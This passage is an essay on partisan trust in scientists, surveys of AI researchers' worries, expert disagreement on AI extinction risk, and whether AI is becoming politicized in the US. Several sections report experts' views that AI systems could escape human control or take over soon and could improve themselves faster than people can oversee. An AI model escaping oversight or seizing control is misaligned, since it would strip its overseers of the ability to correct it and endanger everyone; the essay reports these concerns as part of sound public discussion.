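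Endorsing a politician is riskier for an expert's credibility than advocating a policy. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Zhang (2023) later tested the endorsement's effect by showing it to some Americans. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and were 38% less likely to ask for its articles on COVID-19. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. An AI researcher who calls for slower development can probably keep most of her credibility, at least while neither party is identified with that position. If she endorses a candidate, many of the other candidate's supporters will probably stop listening to her about AI.

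### Changed advice on masks and the partisan fall in trust

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks did not effectively protect the general public from the coronavirus, but that health workers who could not get them would be in danger. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering where they could not keep their distance. Officials had learned that people without symptoms were spreading the disease. But Anthony Fauci, a leading government adviser on the pandemic, said in June that the earlier advice had also reflected a shortage of masks for hospitals.

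New evidence is a good reason to change advice. The shortage was a good reason too, but officials had mixed it with a claim about whether masks work, which they then had to take back. If Adams had only asked people to leave the masks for nurses, the later advice would not have contradicted him.

The timing of the fall in Americans' trust in scientists suggests that this reversal didn't cause it. The Pew Research Center regularly asks how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In late April 2020, about three weeks after the change of advice, 87% had at least a fair amount, the highest figure in Pew's series. By October 2023 the share had fallen to 73%, and a year later it was 76%.

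Most of the fall was among Republicans, whose figure dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in October 2023, then rose to 66% in October 2024. Among Democrats it went from 91% to 88% over the whole period. Both parties heard the same contradictory advice, so the contradiction alone can't explain why only one of them lost so much confidence. President Trump announced the new advice on masks and said in the same briefing that he would not wear one. Republican politicians later opposed many of the restrictions that scientists recommended. Some Republicans may have followed their leaders, while others may have objected to closed schools and businesses on their own. Pew's figures don't distinguish between the two groups.

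### How Americans rate scientists who study AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, measures opinions of scientists on five factors. Credibility covers whether people think scientists are competent and trustworthy and share their values, which is broader than the meaning of the word elsewhere in this account. Prudence covers whether their work creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones. The others are lack of bias, self-correction (whether scientists catch and own up to mistakes) and benefit to the country and to people like the respondent. The centre's survey for 2024 shows how differently people rated three groups:

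| Share of Americans who say the scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 70% | 62% | 49% |
| Are trustworthy | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| Share their values | 36% | 38% | 15% |
| Produce findings that benefit people like them | 60% | 44% | 35% |
| Can be trusted a lot to act in their best interest | 36% | 39% | 12% |

AI scientists came last on every measure, but they trailed scientists in general by more on trustworthiness than on competence. Many respondents had no clear opinion. For example, about half neither agreed nor disagreed that AI scientists shared their values, while 15% agreed and 35% disagreed.

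A later paper, *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), used a panel of American adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025 and again found that people saw AI scientists more negatively than the other two groups. The main reason was the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. In the 2024 survey, 59% agreed that it does and 9% disagreed.

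A low score for prudence could come from people who believe AI scientists' warnings as well as from people who think the scientists are reckless. Many AI scientists say their own work could have terrible unintended consequences, and anyone who believes them will agree with the survey's statement.

A person's ideology and choice of news media predicted their view of climate science, and of science in general, much better than their view of AI science. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". But many people had no firm view, so a party leader who took a strong position could still have persuaded them. Opinions of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as people became more familiar with AI.

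### What AI researchers say they worry about

AI researchers have given survey answers that seem to contradict each other. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed replies from 4,260 of them, collected in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, a category for catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most researchers were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios.

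That conclusion is right, but it applies equally to every other worry on the list. Even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, and job losses for 7.1%. Several of the team's 51 categories are also closely related to existential risk, including alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these total 12%, though the true share may be lower because one answer could fall into up to three categories. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure leaves out people who worried about controlling advanced AI.

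Asking people for their biggest worry also misses those who take extinction seriously but put other problems first, as many American voters did in the poll described earlier.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 2,778 respondents, all researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The Decoder reports that 70% wanted higher priority for research on reducing AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey and treated researchers as if they could see the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggests that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. The survey's lead author defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that misunderstandings have made it seem less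 robust than it is.

Asking people for the probability of extinction makes them consider a danger they might never have raised, and few will answer exactly zero. Asking them to name only one worry makes every danger look minor. Still, the 2023 figures show that many researchers would not dismiss the possibility of extinction, and the 2024 figures show that few regarded it as the main problem.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by late 2026 more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models. In the 2024 survey, four in ten had said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% had said that it should (Tech Brew, 2025). These results alone don't show that researchers became more worried, because the two surveys asked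 different questions, and a researcher could reject both "as quickly as possible" and a slowdown. Researchers may well have become more worried, though, since AI improved enormously between the surveys. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two policies that many researchers would want to keep separate.

The choice of sample could matter just as much. O'Donovan and colleagues invited anyone who had written a paper in several branches of AI, including scientists from other fields who only used AI as a tool. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey. A survey with more AI safety specialists would probably find more support for slowing down, even if nobody had changed their mind. Measuring a change in opinion would require asking similar samples the same question at two different times.

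The 2024 and 2026 results are compatible, because a researcher can favour slowing AI down for reasons other than extinction, such as jobs or hacking. Many also fear that AI will soon improve itself faster than anyone can oversee. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that 20 of the 25 researchers its author interviewed ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

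In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of AI development. Because it asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, people with quite different views of the danger could sign it. The number of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

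### How far apart the experts are

Some well-known specialists think the danger is close. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the American government's testing institute, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, he thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he called for a pause until researchers were much better at controlling and securing them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

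Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They also call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They think the most neglected defence is making society more resilient, and they want institutional reform to achieve this.

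Both sides accept that AI is improving fast, and neither defends leaving things as they are. They disagree largely about what happens next. If Christiano is right, there may be no time to reform institutions, so stopping AI development comes first. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, a long pause would give up real benefits to prevent something that the slower pace of change in the wider world would probably hold back anyway.

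Forecasts also suggest much of the dispute is about speed. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of all people died within five years. The median estimate was 2% if progress was slow and AI was still a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if progress was rapid and AI matched or surpassed the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

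To simplify, suppose that these are the only two possibilities. Someone who accepts both of the experts' figures and thinks rapid progress is 10% likely should put the overall risk at

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%,

while someone who thinks rapid progress is 90% likely should put it at 9.2%. These two people could agree completely about how dangerous each kind of AI would be. Their dispute would also be easier to settle than most disputes about extinction, because they could watch how quickly AI improves. Not all of the disagreement is like this, since the panel's members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

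The panel was less alarmed than Christiano about extinction-scale events, but its members still expected serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70%. Members of the public were less worried than the specialists on this question, giving 35%.

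A journalist covering AI could truthfully report that experts are far apart on the risk of extinction but that the typical expert expects a major accident or attack. Readers may miss the second point if the journalist also quotes one person from each side. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people the exact numbers of economists who agreed and disagreed with various claims. People who also read a comment from an economist on each side judged the experts to be more evenly divided than people who saw only the numbers did.

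### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) shows that the two parties already differ on the pace of AI, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying in late September that it was developing too quickly. The 22-point gap is well beyond sampling error, but majorities of both parties held this view. The gap was larger on climate change, which 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called a major threat to the country in a 2022 Pew survey.

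Democrats and Republicans agreed more on what the government should do. Similar shares of each party wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, both of which the parties already argued about before AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

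The direction of change is more worrying than the size of the gap. According to Pew, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The AP-NORC question is different, but the answers suggest that Democrats may now be the more anxious party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Some Democrats may have grown more worried because a president they distrust is promoting AI, and some Republicans less worried because they trust him. But Democrats may also have reacted to AI itself, for example to its effect on jobs or the environment.

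Researchers could help separate these explanations by repeating an earlier experiment on welfare policy with AI policy. In a study published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students descriptions of a welfare policy and told them which party supported it. Liberal and conservative students mostly backed the policy they believed their own party supported, even when they would otherwise have opposed it, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them.

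Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Repeating the question but naming Sanders to only half of the sample would be a good test of how much Republicans' opinions depend on who made the proposal. If Republican support differed little between the two halves, that would mean Republicans were still judging the proposal itself.

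If opinion on AI were dividing along political lines as it did on climate change, the partisan gap on a repeated survey question would keep widening, most of all among the people who knew the most about AI. In Annenberg's surveys, ideology would begin to predict opinions of AI scientists as strongly as it predicts opinions of climate scientists. People would also start to judge evaluators by party. In 2025 Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap that probably reflects who was president.

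Current evidence suggests that AI is not yet a partisan issue in the way climate change is, though the parties have begun to disagree about how fast it should develop. The next few years are therefore important for anyone who tests AI models. An evaluator whom both parties trust can still change minds on either side by publishing a finding. If one party comes to see the evaluator as aligned with the other, better tests will do little to regain that party's trust.
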